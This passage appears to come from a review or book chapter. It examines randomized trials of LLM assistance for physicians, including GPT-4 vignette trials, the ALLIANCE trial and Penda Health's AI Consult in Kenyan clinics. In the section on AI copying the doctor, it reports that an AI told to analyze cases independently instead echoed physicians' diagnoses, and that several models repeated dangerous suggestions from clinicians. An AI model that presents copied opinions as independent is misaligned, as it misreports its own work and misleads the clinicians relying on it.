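The 50 physicians worked in the United States, mostly in internal medicine, and about half were residents. All of them could use their usual reference works and search engines, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus. Each had an hour to work through up to six vignettes.

The vignettes describe real patients and come from a set of 105 cases used in a 1994 evaluation of four diagnostic programs. Nobody had published the cases, so GPT-4 can't have learned the answers in training. Goh and colleagues also removed phrases that would give a diagnosis away. For instance, they replaced "livedo reticularis" with a description of a purple, red, lacy rash.

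For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored each answer out of 19 without knowing where it came from.

| Part of the answer | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings that support each diagnosis | 6 |
| Findings that count against each diagnosis | 6 |
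| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |

The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so a moderate benefit is still possible. Physicians with GPT-4 were slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, based on 18 answers. The researchers wrote a single prompt in advance, refined it by trial and error, and ran it three times on each case. GPT-4 scored an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians without it, but the confidence interval runs from 2 to 30.

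### Why the doctors gained so little

A physician who copied GPT-4's best answers onto the form would have scored around 90%. All the physicians whose transcripts survived did use the chatbot, so they lost points somewhere between opening it and writing their answers.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians wrote poor prompts. They had no training in prompting, while the model working alone got a polished prompt. The trial data weakly support this explanation. Among physicians who used such chatbots more than once a month, those with GPT-4 scored 5 points higher than those without it, and among the rest there was no difference. But the interval for the frequent users runs from −7 to 16, so the 5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

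Another possibility is that the physicians had already made up their minds. Goh and colleagues don't discuss this, but it fits a study by Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, in which 12 clinicians worked through complex vignettes with an LLM. The clinicians readily gave the LLM plenty of case detail, so their prompts didn't obviously lack information. They then skimmed the reply for one item that confirmed what they thought and moved on. They engaged more deeply when the researchers had them write a note to a specialist and use it as the prompt.

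Some of the resistance may be specific to AI. DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) reports an experiment in which 372 Danish general practitioners estimated the risk of a urinary tract infection. An AI diagnosis persuaded them less than an equivalent rapid test did. Doctors who were merely attached to their own opinions should have resisted both equally. This seems to conflict with the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which doctors followed advice about as often whether it came from an AI or a radiologist. The results may differ because a laboratory test is more familiar evidence than advice from either.

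The rubric may also have favored GPT-4. Twelve of the 19 points are for listing findings for and against the three diagnoses. A physician with about nine minutes per case may leave out a finding that seems too obvious to write down, while an LLM easily writes complete lists. So we can't tell from the 92% score how much more often GPT-4 named the right disease. But the rubric explains GPT-4's high score better than it explains the physicians' failure to improve, because they could have used GPT-4's lists too.

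These explanations are compatible, and the trial can't distinguish between them. It also tested only part of a doctor's job. Somebody had already interviewed and examined each patient and chosen the facts for the vignette, which is much of the first two steps of a diagnosis. Goh and colleagues warn against using the result to argue for AI diagnosis without a physician, though others have since done so.

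### Decisions with no single right answer

In a second trial, access to GPT-4 did help. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) gave 92 physicians five cases about how to manage a patient's care. One topic was a large lump in the lung found by chance on a scan. The best plan might be an immediate biopsy for a patient who is unlikely to return for follow-up, and repeat scans for one who has little time left. The cases were again based on real patients, but nobody's care depended on the answers. Physicians received the information in stages and couldn't change earlier answers.

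Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and those without it scored 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. These scores look low because an expert panel tried to list every reasonable answer for each case, and no one was expected to think of them all.

The training was as basic as in the first trial, but physicians using GPT-4 did as well as GPT-4 alone. This is some evidence against poor prompting being the main problem in the first trial. The two trials aren't cleanly comparable, though, because GPT-4 outperformed unaided physicians by much less in this one, which left a smaller gap for physicians using it to close.

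GPT-4 also helped with diagnosis in the second trial, raising scores by 12 points on questions such as what the lung lump might be. The scoring might matter more than whether a question is about management or diagnosis. Graders gave credit for every appropriate item and took nothing off for wrong ones, so a physician could keep her own plan and add GPT-4's suggestions without having to admit that she had been wrong. The intensive-care doctors who negotiated with treatment advice in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues could also take one part and leave another.

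This kind of scoring rewards long answers. Each extra 100 characters came with about 0.3 more points, and when the researchers adjusted for length, the benefit of GPT-4 shrank from 6.5 points to 3.7. The adjusted figure may understate the benefit, since a physician who considers more of the patient's circumstances will usually write more. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, but when the researchers adjusted for time, the benefit was still 5.4 points.

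Because the rubric ignored wrong answers, one of the researchers separately rated every response for potential harm. With GPT-4, 7.7% of responses might cause severe harm, compared with 7.5% without it. So GPT-4 seems to have given physicians good ideas without removing many dangerous ones.

### How the rebuilt version works

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, started from the 2024 result. They did not change the GPT-4 model, but wrote a long set of standing instructions that made it follow a fixed procedure. The doctor and the AI each analyze the case. The system then produces a table of every diagnosis either proposed, showing who proposed it and a short critique of the evidence for and against it. The doctor can discuss the table with the AI before submitting a final answer.

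Software that critiques a doctor's thinking is an old idea. Everett and colleagues cite ATTENDING, a 1983 program that critiqued a physician's management plan. With an LLM, the doctor can also write her reasoning in ordinary sentences and object to the critique. One participant noticed that the AI had described a patient as having a fever when the temperature in the vignette was only 99.6 °F, and the AI accepted the correction.

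The trial ran in the winter of 2024–25 with 70 US physicians, all but two of them internists. It reused the six vignettes and the 19-point rubric from 2024. In the second-opinion group, 43 physicians first answered a case with conventional resources such as Google or the medical reference work UpToDate. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its response, and revised or kept their answers. In the first-opinion group, 27 physicians pasted in the case at the start and saw the AI's analysis before writing anything.

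| Condition | Answers scored | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 146 | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 146 | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% |

The abstract gives 90% for AI alone, but that is a median, while the physicians' scores beside it are averages. Whichever figure one uses, the physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, and nothing suggests that they did better than the AI alone. This supports the modest version of Friedman's theorem but not the bolder one. The difference between the assisted physicians and the AI alone wasn't statistically significant, but with only 30 AI answers this doesn't show that they were equal. The scoring could also have underrated the AI, because it suggested seven next steps without ranking them and the graders counted only the first three.

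### Where the 75% comes from

The 75% for conventional resources is the average score of the answers that the second-opinion physicians wrote before they saw the AI's. No separate group worked with conventional resources only, so the table does not compare four separate groups.

For that group, the rise from 75% to 82% compares the same physicians before and after AI help. Part of it may have come from taking a second look at the case, which could help even if the AI contributed nothing. These physicians also knew they would get AI help and could change their answers, so they may not have tried as hard the first time. The first-opinion group's 85% comes from different physicians, assigned at random, so a second look can't explain their advantage over the 75% baseline, though low effort on those baseline answers still could.

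The 2024 trial is somewhat reassuring. Physicians in its control group never expected to see an AI's answer, and their median score on the same six vignettes was 74%. If Everett's physicians had been making less effort, we would expect them to have scored lower than that.

Everett and colleagues also compare their results with those of the 2024 trial. Physicians with ordinary GPT-4 barely improved in that trial, whereas physicians with the rebuilt version improved by 7 to 10 points. GPT-4 alone did about as well in both trials, so the researchers credit the new design rather than a better model. But the physicians in Everett's trial also used generative AI more often, with 39% using it at least weekly, compared with 16% in the 2024 trial.

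Even if the design explains the better results, it's unclear which part of it helped. After a demonstration at the start of the session, every physician pasted in the whole vignette and got back a complete analysis. That alone might have fixed whatever went wrong in 2024. The table comparing the two opinions was optional for the first-opinion group, which still had the higher average, and the system failed to show it in 10% of second-opinion cases. To test whether comparing opinions helps, researchers would need another group that gets the same AI analysis without the comparison.

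### What the second opinion changed

The final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call the clinically actionable decisions, are worth only 4 of the 19 points but would matter most to a patient. After physicians saw the AI's second opinion, this part of the score rose in 52 cases, fell in 12, and stayed the same in 83. Eight of the 52 increases were from zero to full marks, and 11 of the 12 decreases were of a single point.

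These changes also ease the doubt about the rubric. They add up to about 0.6 points per case, while the physicians' total score rose by 6.8% of 19 points, or about 1.3 points. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from the four points that don't reward long lists, so the AI did more than help physicians write fuller justifications.

The 12 losses are harder to interpret because a physician loses one point either for changing the right diagnosis to a merely plausible one or for proposing a somewhat worse test. For a real patient, one of those might be trivial and the other fatal. Everett and colleagues say deciding whether to use such a tool requires knowing how often it makes things worse and how badly, and six vignettes can't show either.

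Physicians could be influenced without a long conversation. Fourteen of the 43 in the second-opinion group typed nothing beyond what the procedure required, and all 14 still changed their answers. Almost everyone liked the tool and said they would use it at work, but this is weaker evidence of its appeal because they had volunteered for a study of AI.

### Who should go first

The experiments with wrong advice did not settle whether doctors should commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Everett's trial randomly assigned doctors to see the AI's answer before or after giving their own. Those who saw it first scored 3 points higher overall, but this difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). They also did 8.9% better on the actionable decisions, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

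An earlier experiment with images suggests why. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read animal X-rays with an AI tool. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, and others had to record a provisional answer first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found its advice less useful. Recording an answer first didn't make the work take longer.

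This is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the figure or idea one starts with. Doctors anchor on whichever diagnosis comes first, the AI's or their own, and neither order makes them better at telling which is right.

If that is all the order does, the better order depends on whether the doctor or the AI is more accurate. In the invented example of 100 cases, the AI was right in 20 of the 25 disagreements. Suppose that a doctor who sees the AI's answer first adopts it in 80% of disagreements, that one who answers first adopts it in 40%, and that neither can tell who is right. On average, the first doctor picks correctly in 17 of the 25 disagreements (16 of the AI's 20 correct answers and 1 of her own 5), and the second in 11 (8 and 3). If the AI were right in only 5 of the 25, the first doctor would pick correctly in 8 (4 of the AI's 5 and 4 of her own 20) and the second in 14 (2 and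 12). Everett's AI was more accurate than the physicians, so it is unsurprising that they did a little better when it went first.

A hospital might still prefer that doctors answer first. This keeps them in practice and records what they thought unaided, so the hospital can later check whether the doctor or the AI was right when they disagreed. A hospital also rarely knows in advance whether its AI will perform better than its doctors on its own patients.

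However, Everett's trial doesn't isolate the effect of who answers first, because the two groups got different advice. When the physician answered first, the AI received her answer before giving its advice.

### When the AI copies the doctor

The AI had standing instructions to analyze the case independently before considering the physician's input. The researcher who ran the sessions noticed in the transcripts that it didn't seem to be doing this, and Everett and colleagues checked afterward.

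The researchers took 29 second-opinion cases from two of the vignettes and checked whether the AI's supposedly independent list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's. It did in 48% of them. They then matched the same physicians' diagnoses against the AI's lists from 29 first-opinion cases on the same vignettes, in which the AI had seen no physician's answer, and found all three in only 3%. If the AI had worked independently, the two figures should have been similar. For next steps, the lists overlapped completely in 52% of cases when the AI had seen the physician's answer and 24% when it hadn't.

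The sample is small, but the gap is wide, at 14 cases (48%) against 1 (3%). It arises because an LLM's reply depends on all the text it is given, including any part it is told to disregard. The reliable solution is to send the model only the case, save its answer, and then show it the doctor's.

An AI that copies the physician's diagnosis defeats the purpose of a second opinion. A physician who sees her own diagnosis marked as proposed by both "clinician" and "AI" will naturally become more confident in it. This is a more extreme form of the double counting that Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists, because the radiologist and the AI at least looked at the same X-ray separately. Here, some of the agreement is just the AI repeating the physician's opinion, which is not evidence that she is right.

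Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied the problem on a larger scale, without live physicians or patients. They tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model answered a case alone, then again after seeing a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps and being told to do its own analysis. In one version the clinician was an expert whose list included the right diagnosis, and in the other the clinician had missed it.

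The expert's input raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis in all 21 configurations, by 20 percentage points on average. Some of that gain must come from copying, since the expert's input contained the right diagnosis. The misleading input lowered the share by 5 points on average, but the effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost essentially nothing. GPT-5 lost about 10 points when it answered without reasoning first and 2 to 4 at its higher reasoning settings, but more reasoning didn't help every family of models.

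The misleading clinician also proposed bad next steps, which medical raters had sorted by how much harm they could do. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that the raters thought could lead to death, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, both at their high settings. The newer models mostly kept the right diagnosis but could still repeat a dangerous suggestion.

Lopez and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to run the same model 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Averaged over all the models, this cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5%. The second was to tell the model that the clinician was unsure, which restored the accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input. A doctor could do this herself at no cost, but she would have to express doubt about an answer she may feel sure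 of.

Everett's trial used a GPT-4 model, which may have copied doctors' opinions more than a current model would. Better models won't stop doctors from anchoring on the AI, and that anchoring will probably get stronger as doctors learn that the AI is usually right.

### Arguments in place of a verdict

If whoever speaks first has too much influence, one response is for the AI to give no verdict. The computer scientist Tim Miller (not the Miller who helped build INTERNIST-1) proposed this approach, which he called "evaluative AI", in his 2023 paper *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* The system presents the evidence for and against each of several hypotheses, including any the user suggests, and leaves the choice to her instead of recommending an answer and justifying it. A doctor deciding between gout and an infected joint would get the best case for and against each.

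This resembles Quick Medical Reference, which let a doctor enter her own diagnosis and see what it failed to explain. Goh and colleagues similarly suggested that a chatbot might help more by pointing out findings that don't fit the diagnoses under consideration. It would also suit the clinicians in Rahdari's study who skimmed, because there is no single verdict for them to look for and check off.

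The obvious drawback is that the doctor loses information. Suppose the AI considers gout four times as likely as an infection and is usually right about such things. Two equally long and well-written arguments would hide that from her, and she might choose the infection because she found the wording of its argument more persuasive. An LLM can write a convincing case for almost anything. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians gave up most of their right answers when a wrong one came with a citation that seemed to support it.

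Withholding the AI's verdict makes most sense when the doctor is at least as good as the AI, or when much of what matters isn't in the record. If the AI scores 87% and she scores 75%, she would need to be a very good judge of arguments to make up for not knowing its verdict. Everett's table is a compromise, since it includes criticisms of every diagnosis but still shows which ones the AI proposed. Everett and colleagues would like future versions to include how confident both the AI and the doctor are. That would help only if higher confidence meant a higher chance of being right, which it didn't in the next trial.

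### Certified software that saved time

Prof. Valmed is an LLM system for doctors that received the European Union's CE mark in March 2025, which allows its makers to sell it for medical use. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues tested it in a randomized trial called ALLIANCE and posted the results as a preprint at the end of August 2026. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), the trial's 82 physicians, from seven institutions in Germany and Norway, diagnosed three cases taken from published reports. All three cases involved rare rheumatic or inflammatory diseases, and only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists. No patients took part, although Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) discusses the findings as if they came from real clinical work.

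Physicians first answered each case unaided. Half of them then consulted Prof. Valmed and the other half their usual sources.

| | Prof. Valmed | Usual sources |
|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis right, before | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Leading diagnosis right, after | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Right diagnosis among the top three, after | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The difference in the third row could be due to chance, but the time saving is substantial and can't be explained by chance. Reaching the same answer in less than half the time helps a doctor, provided she doesn't stop looking too early.

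The control group helps in interpreting Everett's trial. Physicians who used the AI raised their accuracy from 22% to 33%, but those who looked things up in the ordinary way improved just as much. Without the control group, the researchers might have credited the AI with the gain. Everett's physicians had already used ordinary resources for their first answers, so they had less to gain from another look, but nobody measured how much less.

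ALLIANCE and the 2024 trial both found that AI didn't make doctors more accurate, apparently for different reasons. In the 2024 trial, GPT-4 did far better than the physicians, but they failed to take advantage of it. In ALLIANCE, Prof. Valmed alone put the right diagnosis first only 33.3% of the time, so physicians who always followed it would have done no better than they did. A system would also score a third if it always solved one of the three cases and never the other two. With so few cases, a different choice of diseases might have produced a very different result.

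The physicians who used Prof. Valmed raised their average confidence in their leading diagnosis from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%. The control group was overconfident as well. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also saw signs that physicians relied on the software too much and seldom too little.

Some of the same researchers had reported a much better result with medical students. In Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with an LLM outperformed both students without one and the LLM alone. This is complementarity, which did not occur in any of this section's trials with physicians. Students took 505 seconds per case with the LLM and 287 without it. The physicians in the management trial, who benefited from GPT-4, also took longer with it, whereas those in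 ALLIANCE were faster with AI but no more accurate. Perhaps an LLM improves answers mainly when people use it to think further about a case rather than to finish sooner. This is only a guess, because the trials differ in their models, cases and participants, but researchers could test it by telling one group to use the AI for speed and another to use it to challenge their first answer.

Across the wider literature, LLMs seem to improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy slightly on average. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) describes a meta-analysis that found a modest gain, well below what LLM promoters had suggested.

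Trials with real patients are much rarer than trials with vignettes. In one of the few from 2026, clinic staff in Nairobi used an AI tool that checked their work (Kim, 2026, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*).

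## An adviser in Kenyan clinics that interrupts only when it finds a problem

The Nairobi tool is called AI Consult. Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 clinics in and around the city, built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o to check its clinical officers' work while they see patients. Clinical officers aren't doctors, but at Penda, as in much of Kenyan primary care, they diagnose and prescribe on their own after three years of study and a year of supervised internship.

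### A button that clinicians often didn't press

The first version of Penda's tool, launched in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians mostly asked about difficult or unclear cases and might skip the tool when a case looked familiar, so it couldn't help a clinician who was wrong and didn't suspect it.

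In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which a clinician had used the button to ask for the AI's advice. In 62% of these visits, the advice led to no change in the notes. The reviewers saw a safety concern in the clinician's original notes in 547 visits, and clinicians removed or reduced the risk after the AI's advice in only 118 of those (22%). The AI gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and 67 of those recommendations (58%) appeared in the final notes. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

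Clinicians seem to have followed bad advice far more readily than good advice, perhaps more because they tended to stay with their own plans than because they preferred bad advice. When the researchers looked again at the most serious harmful responses, they found that in most of them the AI had let an error pass, for example by endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician "adopts" that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas she has to change her plan to benefit from good advice.

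### How the background version works

The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 checks every visit automatically. The record has separate fields for the patient's main complaint, the clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. When the clinician finishes a field and moves on, the software sends GPT-4o everything she has entered so far, except the patient's name. The model also receives instructions that include Kenyan treatment guidelines and examples of minor and serious problems. It returns a color, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

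Green appears as a check mark and means the AI has no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that she must acknowledge before continuing. She can then change her entry or keep it.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a case in which a clinician had diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis, but the patient's blood count also showed anemia with unusually small red cells. AI Consult flagged the anemia, and the clinician added iron deficiency anemia to the diagnosis.

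Much of Penda's design work concerned when to interrupt. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also gave too many red warnings about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold to avoid alert fatigue. Interruptions were still common when the study described below began, with the AI's first response being red for at least one part of the record in about 45% of visits.

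The clinician always writes her own entry before the AI comments on it, like the physicians who got a second opinion in the vignette trials. But she commits to one entry at a time, so a warning about the history can influence the diagnosis she writes a few minutes later. That diagnosis isn't necessarily what she would have concluded unaided. The early checks also give her help with gathering data, which the clinicians in Zhang's sepsis study had wanted. One clinical officer told Kim that she would have missed an infant's heart murmur "on any other day", and credited AI Consult with helping her find it. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

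### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the new version with real patients at 15 clinics from the end of January to mid-April 2025. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians at each clinic to see the AI's responses. In the end, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 didn't. For the 49, the AI ran silently and recorded what it would have shown.

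The groups handled 20,589 and 18,990 visits, a total of 39,579. The paper's headline figure of 39,849 seems to come from swapping two digits, since OpenAI's article gives the first number as 20,859.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They didn't know which clinicians had used AI, or that the study was about AI. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The table covers visits from March onward, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool. Its two columns of error rates are calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

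| Part of the visit | Errors without AI | Errors with AI | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | about 28% | about 19% | 8.8 points | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | about 35% | about 31% | 3.6 points | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | about 35% | about 29% | 5.5 points | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | about 57% | about 49% | 7.2 points | 13% (7 to 18) |

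The tool prevented a diagnostic error in one visit in 18 and a treatment error in one in 14. The result for tests was the weakest, and was no longer clearly significant once the researchers allowed for differences between clinicians and clinics. The raters still found an error in about half of the treatment plans made with AI.

This evidence from live care supports the modest version of Friedman's theorem. It can't show complementarity because the study had no AI-alone condition. GPT-4o could hardly have handled these visits alone, since it relied on the clinician to question and examine the patient.

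Clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with AI and 13.0 minutes without it, although UCSF's *Editor's Pick* praised the tool for reducing errors "without workflow disruption". The extra time was concentrated in visits where the AI ran many checks, which suggests that clinicians spent it dealing with the AI's responses.

### How far to trust the ratings

OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physician raters and took part in the analysis, and it had an interest in a good result for its model. Random assignment and blinded raters limit how much this could have distorted the findings, but a sponsor can still influence what a study measures and emphasizes.

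A bigger problem is that the raters saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the median note in the AI group was about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. A clinician who asked about allergies but didn't write down the answer could look careless to a rater. With AI, the same clinician might record it and get a better score for the same care. Fuller notes probably explain some of the improvement in history-taking. They are less likely to explain why the raters found fewer wrong medicines in the AI group.

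The raters also often disagreed with each other about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement beyond chance was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 1 is perfect. Random disagreement like this tends to hide real differences between groups, so it doesn't cast much doubt on the direction of the results. But an error rate of 49% depends heavily on how strict the raters were.

Penda is also an unusual place to test such a tool. It had used electronic records since 2017, and earlier automatic reminders, together with other quality work, had raised its clinicians' adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. A clinic without the staff to adjust the thresholds and coach its clinicians might benefit much less from the same software.

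### Coaching clinicians to act on red warnings

In the first month, clinicians often ignored the red warnings. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", where the AI's last response on some part of the record was red. This share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the warnings made little difference at first.

Penda's managers reviewed the red warnings, judged most of them sound, and tried to persuade clinicians to use them. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how the tool had helped them. Managers coached individuals, praised those who used the tool well, and told each clinician how their left-in-red rate ranked among their peers. They also urged clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been prescribing first and typing later, when a warning could no longer help. The share left in red fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed near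 40% in the other group.

Errors followed a similar pattern. The tool reduced treatment errors by 4% in the first month and 13% afterward, and diagnostic errors by 6% and then 16%. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching, but Penda also made the software faster and rewrote some of its instructions during the first month. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap, so the size of the coaching effect is uncertain.

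The left-in-red rate measures agreement with the AI, not appropriate reliance on it. One clinician complained that the tool kept giving red warnings about injections even after she had recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. If she rightly gave the injection anyway, the visit would count as left in red. By the end of the study, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates left no visits in red. They may have dealt with every real problem or learned to do whatever made the warning go away.

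### Better first drafts

In the AI group, the share of visits in which the AI's first response to at least one part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study. It stayed at 45% to 50% among clinicians who couldn't see the responses. The same software rated both groups' records, so changes to its instructions don't explain the difference. First responses about the history improved too. Clinicians write the history before they get much feedback on the patient, so they had apparently learned something from earlier patients.

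What they learned is less certain. They may have become better at spotting missing information and unsuitable drugs, or better at writing notes that GPT-4o doesn't flag. Many said in a survey that the tool taught them something, though only 36 of the 57 responded. The tool was on throughout, so the result doesn't rule out deskilling. Penda could find out by recording the AI's responses for a month without showing them to these clinicians.

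### What happened to patients

Penda phones patients eight days after a visit. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. Whether patients later sought care elsewhere is also a doubtful measure of quality, because those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so than those given only appropriate ones.

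*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that began four days after the first study ended. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits to develop the tool but had no part in designing or analyzing the trial.

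Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show that patients did better with AI. The adjustment reverses the direction of the raw result, perhaps because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's.

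The study did confirm that the notes improved. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and for both diagnosis and treatment, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI. Clinicians in the AI group also spent 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, while the model cost 4 cents per patient.

The notes may have improved more than the care did, which would explain why better notes did not lead to better outcomes. Few patients may also have had anything to gain, since about 98% avoided treatment failure without AI. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate but not a modest drop. The researchers were told that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult in the first study during the previous weeks. If the tool teaches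 lasting habits, they would have brought those habits into the trial, narrowing the gap between the groups.

The trial added no incentives to use the advice, and clinicians made limited use of it. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 20% of the warnings in full and 57% in part, and rejected 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases. By their judgment, clinicians often relied too little on the advice. This makes Penda's pressure to clear red warnings look more reasonable, since a clinician who followed every one would rarely have gone wrong.

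### When the AI has nothing to say

A tool that alerts the clinician only when its answer differs from hers saves her from reading advice she doesn't need. In the invented example of 100 cases, the clinician and the AI agreed in 75, and she would get no alerts for those. In the other 25, she would still have to decide whether to change her answer, so this design reduces interruptions without making the disagreements easier to settle.

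The agreements also included 5 cases in which both were wrong. If she takes silence as approval, she will be more confident in those 5 and less likely to look again. AI Consult shows a green check mark when it has no warning to give. Penda added the mark because clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would appear. That was a sensible fix, but it also makes it easier to mistake the absence of a warning for approval.

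Korom and colleagues report how often the raters found an error for each final color. These figures include the group that never saw the colors, so they measure how informative the colors were, not how clinicians reacted to them.

| Final color | History errors | Test errors | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
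| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

Errors were less common when the tool showed green, except in tests, where they were about as common whatever the color. But raters still found errors in a fifth of the diagnoses and a third of the treatment plans that ended in green. Staff at Penda also reported three safety incidents in which clinicians had the tool and it failed to suggest a safer course. One involved a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and another involved a clinician overlooking a positive test for a stomach infection.

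The AI's agreement is also weaker evidence than a colleague's, because the AI receives only what the clinician has typed. If she doesn't notice that a child is breathing fast, the AI won't have that information. What she types also includes her diagnosis. In the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-4o was much less accurate when it was given a clinician's wrong answer, and AI Consult runs on the same model.

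The British mammogram readers described earlier were more likely to miss a cancer when they worked with an AI that had failed to mark it. Nobody has shown a similar effect at Penda. Researchers could test for one fairly directly with the silent recordings. They would take visits where every first response was green and compare the errors of clinicians who saw the check marks with those of clinicians who didn't. The closest result so far is mildly reassuring. In visits where the AI ran only a few checks, treatment errors were about equally common in both groups, although another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, did the judging in that analysis.

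## Dividing the reading of scans between radiologists and AI

AI Consult still comments on the clinician's decisions, so the two can disagree. Another response is to give the clinician and the AI separate work. Most research on this idea concerns radiology, where a department can easily send a scan to a radiologist, an AI or both.

### Role separation

In July 2025 the cardiologist Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the chest X-ray experiment, argued for "role separation" in an editorial in the journal *Radiology*. They start from two errors seen throughout the earlier experiments, deferring to AI too much and deferring to it too little. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). If radiologists and AI never answer the same question, radiologists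 don't have to decide whose answer to trust.

Rajpurkar and Topol describe three ways to divide the work. When AI goes first, it does the initial work, such as gathering the relevant history from the patient's record, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. When the radiologist goes first, she reads the scan, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up. Under case allocation, the department sorts scans by complexity and clarity, assigning some to AI alone, some to radiologists alone, and the rest to both.

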